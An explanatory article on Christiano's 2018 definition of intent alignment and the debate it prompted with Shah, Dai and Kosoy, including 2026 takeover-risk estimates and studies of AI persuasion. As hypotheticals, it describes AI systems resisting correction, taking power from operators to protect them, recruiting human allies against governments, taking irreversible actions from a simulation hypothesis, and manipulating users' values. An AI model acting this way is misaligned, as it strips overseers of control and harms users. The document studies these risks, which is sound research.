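# Paul Christiano's 2018 definition of AI alignment and the debate over it

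## Christiano's definition and the case for it

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the ends people intend for them. Researchers disagree about how much the term covers. On 7 April 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, proposed a narrow definition in a short post, *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*. He called an AI aligned with its operator, the person or group it works for, if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition does not require the AI to succeed or the operator to want anything good. The post also gives his reasons for preferring this definition. The Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, republished it that November, and much of the argument for and against the definition is in the comments below it.

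Christiano finished a PhD in learning theory, the mathematics of how machines learn from data, in 2017. He then joined OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast. He later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He now heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and recently joined OpenAI's board (Patel, 2026).

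The worry behind the post is that a capable AI with different aims from its builders might work against them and resist correction or shutdown, whereas an unskilled one would only waste their time. Christiano considers this worry more urgent now than he did then. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) covers a Toronto lecture in which he described how an AI operating against a company or a government could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. In 2018 he had only recently stopped calling the problem "the control problem", and he used "alignment" only for one way of dealing with it, which is to prevent the AI's preferences from diverging from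 the operator's in the first place. Locking a hostile AI inside a secure computer might protect people, but it would not make the AI better aligned.

### The definition

Christiano calls an AI, A, aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The alignment problem is then how to build powerful AI systems that are aligned with their operators. He notes that this covers getting an AI to try to do the right thing, but not working out which thing is right. An aligned AI would also try to work that out, but it might fail, as a person might.

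His model is a human assistant who is trying their hardest to do what H wants. Such an assistant is aligned with H, and an AI that stood in the same relation to H would solve the alignment problem as he means it. Good assistants still get things wrong, and Christiano lists four kinds of error that are compatible with alignment:

- The assistant misunderstands an instruction, or is wrong about what H wants at a given moment.
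- The assistant knows too little about the world, and so fails to see that an action has a bad side effect.
- The assistant sees the side effect coming but knows too little about H's preferences to realize that H would mind.
- The assistant builds an AI that is not aligned, while attempting to build one that is.

The last of these is far more serious than the others, because a well-meaning AI that designs its own successor badly could cause the situation that alignment is supposed to prevent. Under the definition, that AI would still have been aligned. Christiano accepts this because he uses "aligned" to describe only the assistant's motives. More knowledge or ability makes an assistant better and less often mistaken about what H wants, but not more aligned. However, if an assistant cannot even recognize H or communicate with H, it may be meaningless to ask whether the two are aligned.

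The phrase "trying to do what H wants" is ambiguous, and Christiano uses the philosophical terms *de dicto* and *de re* to specify which meaning he intends. Suppose A buys apples for H because it thinks H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges. On the de re reading ("about the thing"), A is not trying to do what H wants, because H wants oranges and A is not trying to get them. On the de dicto reading ("about what is said"), A is trying to do what H wants, because it aims to do whatever H wants and buys apples only because it believes H wants them. Christiano intends the de dicto reading, so he counts the AI in this example as aligned.

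Under the de re reading, an AI would become more aligned simply by learning a fact about fruit, and a perfectly aligned AI would need perfect knowledge of its operator. Christiano grants that the de re reading or some broader definition would be defensible, but he likes them less because they include many subproblems that he considers much less urgent and that probably require quite different techniques. Critics dispute the claim about urgency.

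On the de dicto reading, an aligned A will also try to find out what H wants, since H presumably wants it to take some trouble over this rather than guess carelessly. For Christiano, whether A should ask about apples and oranges depends on such things as how much the decision matters to H, how confident A is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. Suppose, for illustration, that the wrong fruit would cause H 10 units of annoyance, a question would cause 2, and A is 70% sure that H wants apples. The expected annoyance from buying apples without asking is then 0.3 × 10 = 3, so A should ask. At 90% confidence it falls to 1, so A should just buy the apples. An aligned A can still make mistakes about when to ask, for instance by misjudging when H is happy to be interrupted and so keeping quiet when it should have asked.

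### What the definition leaves imprecise

Christiano calls his definition "extremely imprecise". He expects it to correspond to some more precise concept, but thinks it may not become clear whether it does until the field has made significant progress.

One unclear term in the definition is "trying", because it is hard to say how words like "motive" or "incentive" apply to an AI. Christiano thinks it is a mistake to treat the objective a system was trained on as its motive, and he uses humans as a counterexample. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that humans are trying to maximize it. People want food, company, sex and good standing, which tended to go along with having descendants in the environments where these wants evolved, and many people use contraception. Similarly, developers might train an AI to earn high ratings from its users and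 end up with a system that wants the ratings, the users' satisfaction, or something else that went along with both during training. The training objective does not determine which, so even a developer who has chosen it well still has to find out what the system is trying to do.

The other is "what H wants", which Christiano considers even more problematic. He makes clarifying this expression part of the alignment problem, since nobody can build an AI that aims at what H wants without a workable account of what that is. This is slightly at odds with his leaving out the question of which thing is right. The division seems to be that the designers must make the phrase clear enough for an AI to aim at, while the AI finds out what H actually wants. In the comments, Christiano added that he meant an idealized sense of "want", which is hard to define, rather than whatever H happens to wish for at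 the moment.

### Two ways of dividing the work

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI alignment, gave the fullest explanation of why such a loose definition is worth using, in the most praised comment of the thread. One reader later nominated the post for the forum's review of the year's best writing mainly because of Shah's comment.

Shah considers how to divide the larger goal of building AI systems that do what people want. Researchers had long used what he calls the definition-optimization decomposition, in which they first define the desired behavior and then build a system that optimizes for it. Ambitious value learning, a research program to infer a complete account of human values, is an attempt at the first step. Shah reads Christiano as instead proposing a motivation-competence decomposition, in which the first step is to build an AI that is trying to do what people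 want and the second is to make it competent enough to succeed.

If an AI is to manage a household budget, the older division requires its designers to first define a good budget, with the right weight in all circumstances for savings, dentistry, school trips and everything else the family cares about. They then build a system that finds the budget that scores highest by that definition. Under Christiano's division, they first build an AI that tries to manage the money as the family would like. It may make mistakes at first, such as forgetting that the car insurance is due in March or buying the wrong brand of coffee, and the remaining work is to make it better at the job.

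Shah claims six advantages for the newer division, mainly that it puts the major, urgent difficulty into a single subproblem. An AI that tries to help can still make mistakes, but he thinks it is much less likely to cause something like human extinction, unless it builds an unaligned successor. Under the older division into definition and optimization, safety depends on both parts, because the designers have to get the specification right and also make sure that the optimizer pursues it robustly.

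Another advantage is that humans already seem to solve the motivation problem. Shah can easily imagine a person who is sincerely trying to help him, but not really one who knows how to derive the best possible behavior for his goals, or who could carry out such behavior for an arbitrary goal. This is good evidence that minds with helpful motives can exist, but weaker evidence that engineers can produce one, because a helpful person has a human brain and upbringing, and Shah does not explain in his comment how to give a machine the same motive.

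Shah also finds the idea of motivation easier to apply to systems without much capability, though they still need some minimum. A program that recognizes handwritten digits is useful, but it makes little sense to ask whether it is trying to help anyone. Later in the thread he set that minimum rather high, saying that probably all the deep learning systems of the time were too weak for coherent talk of their motivation. The idea therefore loses much of this advantage for the systems of 2018.

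Shah also made two points about research practice. The field had long worked with definition and optimization by modeling AI systems as expected utility maximizers, agents that score every outcome and choose the action with the highest average score. Shah thought this had produced many negative results and few positive ones. His second point was that the newer division leaves room for the AI and people to interact, while the older one makes that awkward. For example, the household helper can ask the family a question halfway through the month, but a designer who has already fixed the definition of a good budget has no obvious place for the answer.

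### Why small errors might stay small

The remaining advantage, perhaps the most interesting, is that safety seems to decline more slowly and smoothly when something is slightly wrong. Shah supports this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

In the household budget example, suppose the family has 1,000 euros a month left after rent and bills, of which *s* goes into savings and *e* to everything else, so that *s* + *e* = 1,000. Let the family's real satisfaction be √*s* + √*e*, so that each further euro of either kind matters a little less than the one before. The designers' definition, however, counts only savings. The family begins with 200 euros in savings and a satisfaction of 42.4. As the optimizer raises savings to 500 euros, satisfaction climbs to 44.7, and the faulty definition seems to work. Past 500, satisfaction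 falls, and past 800 the family is worse off than at the beginning. A thorough optimizer continues to 1,000, which leaves no money for anything else, including the dentist, and lowers satisfaction to 31.6. The definition was a decent guide while the system optimized for it weakly, but under strong optimization its omission of other spending did serious harm.

Suppose a helper is trying to find the split the family would like but is slightly bad at it, and saves 550 euros when 500 would be best. Satisfaction drops by about a tenth of one percent. The curve is almost flat near the best point, so a small error in any direction lowers satisfaction only slightly.

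Shah hopes that a slight flaw in an AI's motivation might also make little difference, because of something like a basin of attraction around corrigibility. An AI is corrigible if it stays open to correction and does not take power from its operator. The idea is that a roughly corrigible AI will let its operator find and fix its remaining faults, so its motivation will improve over time. Shah says that a lot depends on what "slightly worse" means for motivation, but he is optimistic.

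The comparison assumes that the helper does not follow its best guess to the extreme. A well-meaning helper that was quite certain the family cared only about savings would also put away all 1,000 euros and leave the family at the same 31.6. Good motives alone therefore do not keep the errors small. The helper must also treat its guess as a guess and check before doing anything drastic, and the family must be able to notice a mistake and undo it, as it can with most household mistakes. If an AI makes large and irreversible decisions, the argument must also assume that it will recognize which decisions those are, which depends partly on its competence.

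### The price in precision

Shah conceded three drawbacks to the newer division. It is imprecise and informal, whereas the older one can use the mathematics of expected utility. Little work had used it by 2018, so it was not obvious that progress was possible. He also suspected that many researchers would say the change achieves nothing, because any sufficiently intelligent system will be well described as an expected utility maximizer with its own goals, so the familiar problems would return.

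This last objection draws on coherence arguments. If an agent's choices cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility, then in principle someone could offer it a series of trades that it would accept but that would be certain to leave it worse off. A highly intelligent agent should avoid such losses, so it should look like a maximizer. Shah did not find this compelling, and argued in a later essay that one can describe any behavior as maximizing some utility function if the function may range over whole histories of the world. The description alone therefore does not imply that an agent pursues goals in the dangerous way. This reply leaves open whether the AI systems that companies build will pursue goals like that.

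Reviewing the post after its nomination, Shah returned to the definition's lack of precision. He wrote that he still agreed with his earlier comment and had come across another argument, that intent alignment, as Christiano's sense of the word was by then called, looks like a generalization of assistance games. Assistance games, also known by the older name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, are a mathematical model of a machine helping a person. Filan (2021) interviewed Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked on them as a doctoral student at Berkeley, about questions they formalize, such as when an AI should defer to people.

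In an assistance game, a human and a machine act in the same world and share a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Only the human knows the function. The machine starts with a probability for each possible function and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward given those probabilities. Knowing the function would help it get more reward, so it has a reason to watch the human and ask questions.

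In the household, the machine might start by assigning a 50% probability that the family cares only about savings and a 50% probability that it also cares about health. The machine cancels a dental appointment to save money, and the family rebooks it. If the family would rebook with probability 0.6 if it cares about health and 0.1 if it cares only about savings, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it cares about health from 50% to about 86%. The machine then stops cancelling dental appointments, even without an explicit rule against it.

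Shah argues that an AI trying to help should do all this of its own accord. Someone who wants to help a person has reason to form beliefs about what that person cares about, and to gather information that improves those beliefs. The model produces this behavior only under certain assumptions, such as that the human has a fixed reward function and knows what it is. Few families have such a reward function, and their wishes about money change when a child is born. Shah hopes that intent alignment could produce the same good behavior without these assumptions.

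An assistance game specifies step by step how the machine reasons, while Christiano's more general definition gives only the motive that should lead to such reasoning. Developers train a neural network by shaping its behavior on examples, not by writing its reasoning. Many different internal programs can produce that behavior, and only some of them keep track of what a person might want. For a neural network, Shah's hope therefore depends on training having produced the motive.

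## Wei Dai's objection that well-meaning AI could still corrupt human values

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, was the most persistent critic in the comments. He thought Shah's split between motivation and competence might be useful for breaking up a large problem, but he objected to the priorities that came with it. Under that split, helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation both count as competence problems. Dai considered these problems crucial and urgent, and he thought that calling only the motivation part "alignment" implied that they mattered less. He wrote that using the word in Christiano's sense felt like agreeing to Christiano's ranking of the problems, even when everyone knew which sense he meant.

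Dai's main concern was value corruption, in which human values change for the worse. He thought an AI could cause this while sincerely trying to help.

### How a helpful AI could do it

A machine learning program that recognizes photographs well can fail on pictures unlike those it learned from, and an attacker can often make it misread a picture by changing it slightly. Dai saw no reason why human values should be free of similar faults. People developed their moral judgment in a fairly narrow range of circumstances, and a powerful AI could quickly take them outside that range.

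A well-meaning AI could corrupt people's values by giving them power faster than their moral development can keep up. Someone who treats the neighbors decently may have no sensible view on how to rule a space colony or a vast virtual world, and an AI might hand over that much power within a few years. An AI could also offer new pleasures that some part of human motivation cannot resist, as video games and social media already do for some people.

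Even a search for ways to improve people's lives has this problem. Suppose an AI considers a million possible futures and recommends the one that a family would rate highest. The search will favor good futures, but also ones that the family greatly overrates. The AI might also write moral arguments at the family's request, and these could be wrong but extremely persuasive.

The AI in these cases has no hidden aim. It is still aligned on Christiano's de dicto reading, and the damage counts as a mistake. Dai accepted that some of this would happen without AI, since people invent new addictions anyway. But he worried that AI would speed up such inventions more than it sped up the understanding needed to handle them safely.

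He also pointed out that if Alice would gain by manipulating Bob, an AI aligned with Alice may help her do it. Shah hoped that Bob's own AI would protect him if it was about as capable as Alice's. That requires defending against manipulation to be roughly as easy as manipulating someone, and Shah said he had not thought much about whether it is.

### Why asking the human may not be enough

Shah first answered that a well-motivated AI would easily realize that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. Dai agreed that realizing this would be easy, but thought that helping would be much harder. He also asked how the AI could recognize a high-impact action before it knew what mattered. For example, a negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, might conclude that all resources should go toward preventing space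 colonization. To them, a year spent on anything else is an irreversible loss. Almost any action could therefore be high-impact if an AI is very unsure of its operator's values.

Alex Turner, who was working on ways to limit the side effects of AI, thought this was too pessimistic. He proposed penalizing an AI for changing how well it could achieve various goals, even goals chosen at random, and said that his unpublished experiments produced the desired caution. Such a penalty might stop an AI from seizing a power grid, but it is less clear that it would stop an AI from changing one person's mind in a conversation.

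Shah compared the AI to an employee who knows when to check with the manager. It would not need a perfect theory of impact, only a sense of which actions people would think it crazy to take without their approval. Dai replied that the problem lies with the manager. He suggested thinking of a human as a badly designed AI that is full of security holes, is confused about its own goals, and has passed safety tests on only a narrow range of inputs, so a much more powerful system cannot safely ask it arbitrary questions. If an AI asks a family whether to make a digital copy of their dying grandfather, they can answer, but they have no experience that would make the answer reliable, and the AI's explanation may determine what they say.

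Dai concluded that the AI would have to break a hard decision into smaller questions that people can handle, then infer what they would say about the whole. If it did this badly, it could reach the wrong conclusion or corrupt the people it consulted. Shah agreed that this was not easy. He proposed expanding what AI systems do gradually and requiring long deliberation before any action with large effects. He also thought an AI could learn from history that people dislike what great power does to its holders, but he had no answer for dangers without a precedent. His proposal depends on operators' willingness to wait, and Dai expected cautious AIs to be at a disadvantage against less cautious rivals.

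### The 2018 estimates

Christiano agreed that value corruption was a real problem and said he would be happy to fund work on it. He ranked alignment higher because of rough numbers, not because of any argument of principle. He put the chance that AI would be clearly superhuman within 20 "subjective years" at more than one in three. The phrase seems to mean years measured by how much thinking and change they contain, rather than by the calendar. In those cases, he estimated, misalignment would destroy perhaps 20% of the total value of the future. Taking one third as the probability, the expected loss is

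1/3 × 20% ≈ 6.7% over 20 years, or about 0.3% a year.

Christiano guessed that work on how society's values change would be perhaps ten times less cost-effective. Dai at first took this to mean that only about 2% of the future's value was at risk, but Christiano explained that the factor of ten referred to the return on the work, which can be low even when the loss is large.

Christiano gave two main reasons for expecting a low return. First, people who care about the problem already have a fair idea of what to do once alignment is solved. They can let AI handle economic competition while they reflect at their own pace, protected from competitive pressures. In the extreme version, a person would reflect in isolation and take control of their resources only when ready. Second, most people do not much care how their values change, so better understanding might not help them. Dai drew nearly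 the opposite conclusion from this indifference. He argued that if users do not care, the designers of their AI systems have more influence over what happens to their values, and it should be easier to persuade a few designers than all the users.

Christiano also outlined the strongest argument he could see for Dai's position. Human values might be so sensitive to their surroundings that one generation of change could halve the value of the future. He thought it plausible, perhaps 50% likely, that AI would speed up harmful change far more than it sped up understanding of how to prevent it. Several generations' worth of change might then happen before anyone had done enough new work on the problem. He was wary of this argument because it depends on several uncertain claims all being true.

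Dai's estimate was much higher. Given superhuman AI within the same 20 subjective years, he considered the existential risk from well-motivated AI corrupting human values comparable to the risk from badly motivated AI, and put each above 20%. He admitted that he did not know how to persuade Christiano of this. Both men's estimates were personal judgments, and neither offered data to support them.

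Dai's argument from neglect depends less on agreement about the size of the risk. By his count, about 20 full-time researchers were working mainly on AI motivation and none on value corruption. If staffing should be proportional to risk, a risk one tenth as large should still have two researchers. Christiano thought it was about right to have ten times as many people working on motivation as on changes in values. Both men's reasoning therefore supported having at least a couple of people work on value corruption, even though they disagreed widely about the risk.

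Christiano also conceded that it was bad to use a definition to raise or lower the priority of research, and that he should not have given lesser urgency as a reason for leaving problems out. He did not think alignment obviously deserved priority over Dai's problems. He later partly withdrew the concession, deciding that his original wording did reflect his view. He saw his definition as picking out one high-priority problem, without claiming to include every such problem, while a broader definition would mix more and less important work. The sentence about urgency is still in the post.

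### Is it a problem for AI researchers?

Shah thought that most of Dai's problems called for coordination among people rather than better AI. An AI that wants to help its operators will assist them if they agree that they need to think carefully about their values, but he saw little hope of designing one that would make them do so if they do not agree. A well-motivated AI should already provide any protection against value corruption that its operator would want on reflection. If engineers built in protection that the operator would not want even on reflection, they would have no obvious source for the AI's instructions, and the operator would have no reason to use the system. Shah was weakly optimistic that people would coordinate well enough to handle such problems.

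Dai asked why the same optimism would not also make work on AI motives less urgent. If people could coordinate that well, they could stop or delay AI development until researchers had solved the motivation problem. Shah answered that AI development was already under way and hard to interrupt, whereas norms for using advanced AI were not yet established. People also find it easier to accept limits on their future selves, as someone might postpone a trip to Mars if they were about to get a hovercar. Dai then asked whether people should have expected, when AI itself was new, that they would coordinate to stop it. Shah's distinction has some force, but it is a weak reason to postpone the technical work.

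Shah's argument also assumes that a willing AI is able to help, but a well-meaning AI could still give bad advice to a user who wants its help. Dai's technical proposals therefore called for AI that was at least as good at philosophical questions as at technical ones, so that a user could ask it whether a moral argument was sound or merely persuasive. Christiano thought that improving AI's relative ability at such questions was among the most promising ways to address the problem.

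### Current wants and idealized wants

Some of the disagreement came from the word "wants". Dai took it in its everyday sense, as a person's current understanding of what they want. In that sense, an AI that faithfully serves a person's mistaken moral views is aligned even when the results are terrible. Christiano used the word in an idealized sense, closer to what the person would want after considering what they had missed. For him, putting "truly" before "values" only added emphasis. Dai thought most readers would miss the idealized sense, especially as Christiano also wrote about values evolving, which makes more sense for a person's current values than for their true ones. Dai suggested using adjectives to distinguish the two senses.

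This led them to moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or prefers. Christiano had described the problem in terms of people's preferences about how society's values evolve. Dai objected that a mathematician wants mathematical beliefs to be true, not merely to evolve in a preferred way. If morality is similar, people can be wrong even about how they want their values to develop.

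Suppose a user asks an AI for help finding their true values by spending a year with a charismatic teacher. Dai argued that if there are no moral truths, the AI can only check whether the user really wants to do this. If moral truths exist, it can also judge whether the year is likely to lead the user to them, and warn the user if it isn't. Christiano replied that an AI serving the user's idealized wants would have reason to give the warning either way, because the user presumably wants to avoid being misled. He thought the important difference was between current and idealized wants, and that whether moral truths exist made little difference to how one should build the AI.

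His reply narrows the disagreement about realism but still leaves value corruption outside alignment, because an AI can aim at a person's idealized preferences and still talk the person into a false moral view by mistake.

### The dispute in 2026

Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano, in the first of his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By this he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and people would be no more able to stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He put the risk at about 50% if development continues as fast as possible. On a podcast a week later, he told Patel that the risk over the next year was nearer 10% than 1%, and that without a slowdown there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within that year.

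In 2018 he had given similar odds of superhuman AI over 20 subjective years. Replacing 20 years with one in that calculation, while keeping the 20% loss, raises the expected annual loss from about 0.3% to almost 7%. Dai's estimate for value corruption was also conditional on superhuman AI, so an earlier arrival raises the expected annual loss from corruption in the same way. Speed alone does not change which problem is larger, but it leaves less time for the gradual approach that Shah described, and a takeover would end human deliberation altogether, which is a strong reason to deal with motives first.

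Dai has meanwhile made a stronger argument from neglect. *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025) calls a safety problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow deployment while it looks unsolved. Solving such a problem removes a reason to wait, so it may hasten the deployment of an AI that still has problems nobody in charge has noticed. On this view, more work on legible problems can do harm. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025) lists less obvious problems, including AI manipulating people, intentionally or not, and AI giving people power that corrupts their values or "perhaps" reveals what they were all along. If power only reveals people's values, protecting those values would not help.

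One commenter on *Problems I've tried to legibilize* argued that a problem discussed for years without a clear story of how it leads to catastrophe probably does not lead to one. That is a fair challenge to the more abstract items on the list, but less so to mass persuasion, which is easy to picture. In the same discussion, Dai said that pausing AI should be the main plan, with improving AI's philosophical ability as part of the backup. He also discussed his concern that this ability will lag behind coding and mathematics in *Could AI help solve philosophy*, his 2026 interview with the research group Forethought. That concern also bears on Christiano's hopes. Christiano told Patel that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope was for AI systems to find the solution themselves. People would then have to judge AI-written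 arguments on questions where their own judgment is weak.

Researchers can now measure some of the harm Dai described in 2018. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classification to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that a conversation might distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to act against their values. Severe potential for distorted value judgments appeared in roughly one conversation in 2,100. In some conversations, the assistant passed firm moral judgment on people in the user's life, or wrote entire personal messages that users seemed to send unchanged. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for such distortion, so a developer who trains an assistant on approval could unintentionally make the problem worse.

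The study looked at transcripts and did not follow users over time, so it cannot show how many people's values changed. Experiments can better show cause and effect, and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports three, with almost 77,000 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the techniques that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. This supports Dai's point that an argument can become more convincing as it becomes less reliable. But the researchers had the models try to persuade people, which an assistant trying to help might not do, and they measured political opinions rather than deeper values. People also sometimes change their values for good reasons, so a change is not necessarily corruption. To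 tell the difference, a researcher would need an account of what a person would want after careful reflection, and neither study provides one.

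## Whether an AI's motives can be told apart from its mistakes

Christiano's definition depends on distinguishing an AI that tries to help but makes mistakes from one that is not trying to help. In April 2018, Dai asked where the line between them falls, in a discussion of corrigibility that led Christiano to write his post. Dai imagined an AI that uses a hand-written algorithm to infer what its user wants and then pursues it. The AI generally works well, but it fails to infer that the user objects to "mindcrime", meaning here the running of simulated minds that suffer. Dai assumed Christiano would call this AI aligned. But an AI can be wrong about a person's values in many ways and to any degree. Dai thought some errors must be so bad that the AI would no longer count as trying to do what the person wants, but he did not know which errors those were.

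Christiano considered an AI aligned if it is trying to do what the user wants but makes a moral error, such as failing to notice that mindcrime is a problem. He did not consider an AI aligned if it secretly plots to kill everyone, because it knows the user does not want this and hides the plot for that reason.

The cases differ in what the AI knows about the user's wishes, regardless of how much harm it does. An aligned AI could cause suffering in billions of simulated minds, while an unaligned one might fail at its plot and hurt nobody. Christiano accepted that an AI trying to do what its user wants could even kill everyone in secret by mistake, and he thought any sensible definition would have to allow for this. Secrecy is therefore good evidence of a bad motive, but not proof.

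Christiano later described some harder cases to Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. In one, somebody threatens to blow up the world and the AI gives in, although its user would on reflection have wanted it to refuse. In another, the AI accepts a risk of extinction that the user would consider too high. Christiano did not count either as an alignment failure, since people would face such decisions with or without AI.

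He also thought that an AI could be aligned without being corrigible. An AI that correctly pursued a person's long-term values might take power away from that person for a while, to grow faster or to keep them safe. Shah's hope that small flaws in motivation will correct themselves depends on corrigibility, which a good motive does not guarantee.

### Dai's test with unlimited computing power

Dai suggested a more formal definition, in which an AI is X% aligned if it would achieve X% of the greatest value physically possible in the universe when given infinite computing power. The test is appealing because unlimited computing removes the mistakes an AI makes for lack of thought, so any remaining shortfall should reflect its aims.

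Christiano objected that the test reveals nothing about how an AI behaves on a real computer, where errors from its imperfect model of people are very important. He also thought unlimited computing power made the problem too easy, because designers could pass the test by copying human brains in detail and running the copies very fast. That method has little in common with the approaches he considered promising.

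Dai replied that an AI made of such copies would also seem to be trying to do what its user wants, so Christiano's definition would count it as aligned too. He had also understood that definition to set aside the same errors that Christiano now called important. Christiano restated his two cases, saying that the mindcrime error matters a great deal in practice but is still not an alignment failure.

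Christiano sketched an ideal that he called asymptotic alignment. Given infinite computing power and perfect information about its operator, an asymptotically aligned system would make the best decisions according to the operator's preferences. "Preferences" here stands for a concept that nobody has yet defined. He did not see how to turn this ideal into a definition for real machines. No real AI will know every relevant fact about a person, so any usable definition has to tolerate some errors, and he thought nobody had convincingly specified which ones. He preferred to work on the problem first and expected a precise definition to be easier to find afterward. Dai answered that other people could hardly help with the problem while they were unsure what its central word meant.

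### A careless question to a powerful machine

In the comments on the post, Dai tried to show that even Shah's two-part split fails in some cases. In Dai's example, engineers build a perfect imitation of a human who sincerely wants to help the operator. It has the right motive but only human ability. To make it more capable, they connect it to an "oracle", a superintelligent system that answers questions. The imitation carelessly asks an unsafe question, the oracle begins optimizing for something harmful in order to answer it, and the world is destroyed. Dai asked whether this was a failure of motivation or of competence.

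Shah first said this was clearly a failure of competence, since the imitation did not want to destroy the world and did not foresee that its question would do so. Dai pointed out that once the oracle had begun its harmful optimization, the system as a whole was no longer trying to do what the operator wanted. Shah replied that he had meant only the imitation. He would not describe the combined system as having a single motivation, but if pressed, he would say that it failed on motivation.

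This answer was a problem for Christiano's own research. He hoped to build capable AI by approximating HCH, an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers questions with help from many copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. HCH also has many parts, so if the idea of motivation does not apply to such systems, it does not apply to the kind of AI Christiano wanted to align.

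Christiano disagreed with Shah and thought a group of agents could be trying to do something, just as a single agent could. In his view, the oracle is not aligned when it receives a question that triggers harmful optimization, and the combined system is not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such a question. For systems that try to do several things at once, he offered a revised definition: an AI is aligned if everything it is trying to do is what the operator wants. He was not satisfied with this either. Shah came to roughly agree with him, and suggested that HCH, unlike the imitation with its oracle, might be coherent enough to have a single motivation. Dai doubted this, because an incompetent person at the top of HCH could also ask bad questions.

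Dai concluded that alignment, in this sense, depends on the situation a system is in as well as on the system itself. He asked when, in that case, anyone could call an AI aligned without qualification. Perhaps it would be enough to expect that its users could keep it out of situations where its alignment fails. Engineers often certify things this way, as when they rate a bridge for a maximum load, but they can weigh a truck before it crosses. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether a question is safe to ask a superintelligent oracle.

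The label also affects who works on what. Dai imagined that safety researchers had worked out in advance which questions the oracle could safely answer. He found it very strange not to count this as alignment work, but Shah said it would improve the imitation's competence. Such work would save the world in this example, but Shah's ranking would make it look less urgent.

The older division, into defining the goal and optimizing for it, may not make failures much easier to classify. Dai thought it would be easy to trace a failure to one part or the other, but Shah could not say which part had failed in the oracle example. Christiano added that the AI systems that companies were likely to build would probably not fit the older division at all.

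### When a mistake is as dangerous as a bad motive

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, made a more general criticism when she reviewed the post after its nomination. She argued that well-intentioned mistakes could be sophisticated plans that are catastrophic for the user. The household assistant who buys the wrong fruit does little damage because its ability to plan is as limited as its understanding, but an AI might plan far better than any human while understanding its user badly.

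One of Kosoy's examples is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches what people do and infers the reward function that would explain it. The inference depends on assumptions about how people behave. For instance, if the machine assumes that everyone plays chess as well as possible, it will conclude from a beginner's lost games that the beginner likes to lose. Kosoy asked whether a machine that inferred an entirely wrong reward function was still trying to do what its user wants, and how this differed from pursuing something unrelated to the user's wishes. Shah answered that such a machine was not aligned, though he could see that the case was fuzzy. He was more certain that it was not corrigible.

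His answer is hard to reconcile with his example of the apples and oranges. The assistant who buys apples is also wrong about what its operator wants, yet Christiano counts it as aligned. One possible difference is that the assistant would change its mind if the operator mentioned oranges, whereas a machine with a fixed theory of human behavior might interpret even a complaint as something the operator enjoys making. Whether an AI counts as trying to do what its operator wants would then depend partly on its openness to correction, although Christiano had treated the two as separate.

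Kosoy's other example concerns an AI, Alpha, that comes to believe it may be living in a simulation run by another agent, Beta. Alpha has never met Beta, but one of the many hypotheses it considers is that an agent like Beta created everything it observes. Under this hypothesis, the simulated world looks exactly like the real one until a chosen moment, when some irreversible action becomes the right thing to do. If Alpha finds the hypothesis convincing, it takes that action in the real world, which benefits Beta and ruins Alpha's user.

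Shah thought this possible but surprising, especially for an AI trained to be corrigible. If Alpha could predict that its user would forbid the action, then taking it would show that Alpha was not corrigible and probably not aligned. Christiano had applied the same test of knowledge to the secret plot. Kosoy replied that Alpha might predict that its user would approve, because the user in Beta's simulation would, and that Alpha would then pass the test and still destroy what its user cares about.

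The example is remote from ordinary engineering, and Shah saw no argument that it was likely. Kosoy answered that even an unlikely risk can be urgent if it is large and may take a long time to solve. She also meant the example to show that intent alignment is hard to define, even informally.

### Guarantees about results

Kosoy preferred to judge an AI by its results, using what she called a subjective regret bound. Regret is the amount by which an AI does worse than it could have done if it had known from the start what kind of world it was in, including what its user wanted. The AI begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible world. Its subjective regret is the average over those worlds:

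regret = sum over worlds of P(world) × (best possible result − AI's result)

A regret bound is a proof that an AI's regret stays below some limit. Suppose an AI will buy fruit for a family 100 times, and the prior probability is 70% that the family wants apples and 30% that it wants oranges. Each wrong purchase causes the family 10 units of annoyance, and each question causes 2. An AI that always buys apples has a regret of 100 × 0.3 × 10 = 300. An AI that asks once and remembers the answer has a regret of 2, and neither calculation requires deciding whether the AI meant well.

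The guarantee depends on the prior. If the prior had ruled out oranges, the AI that always buys apples would have zero regret, even in a family that hates apples. Asking also works only because the AI can recover from a bad purchase. Shah pointed out that where some actions are irreversible, a proof must assume that the user or the AI already knows which ones to avoid. Kosoy agreed that assumptions were necessary and proposed a prior under which some actions are safe in the short term, such as leaving the world alone and asking the user carefully limited questions. This prior would exclude hypotheses like Beta's, which would push Alpha to act without consulting anyone.

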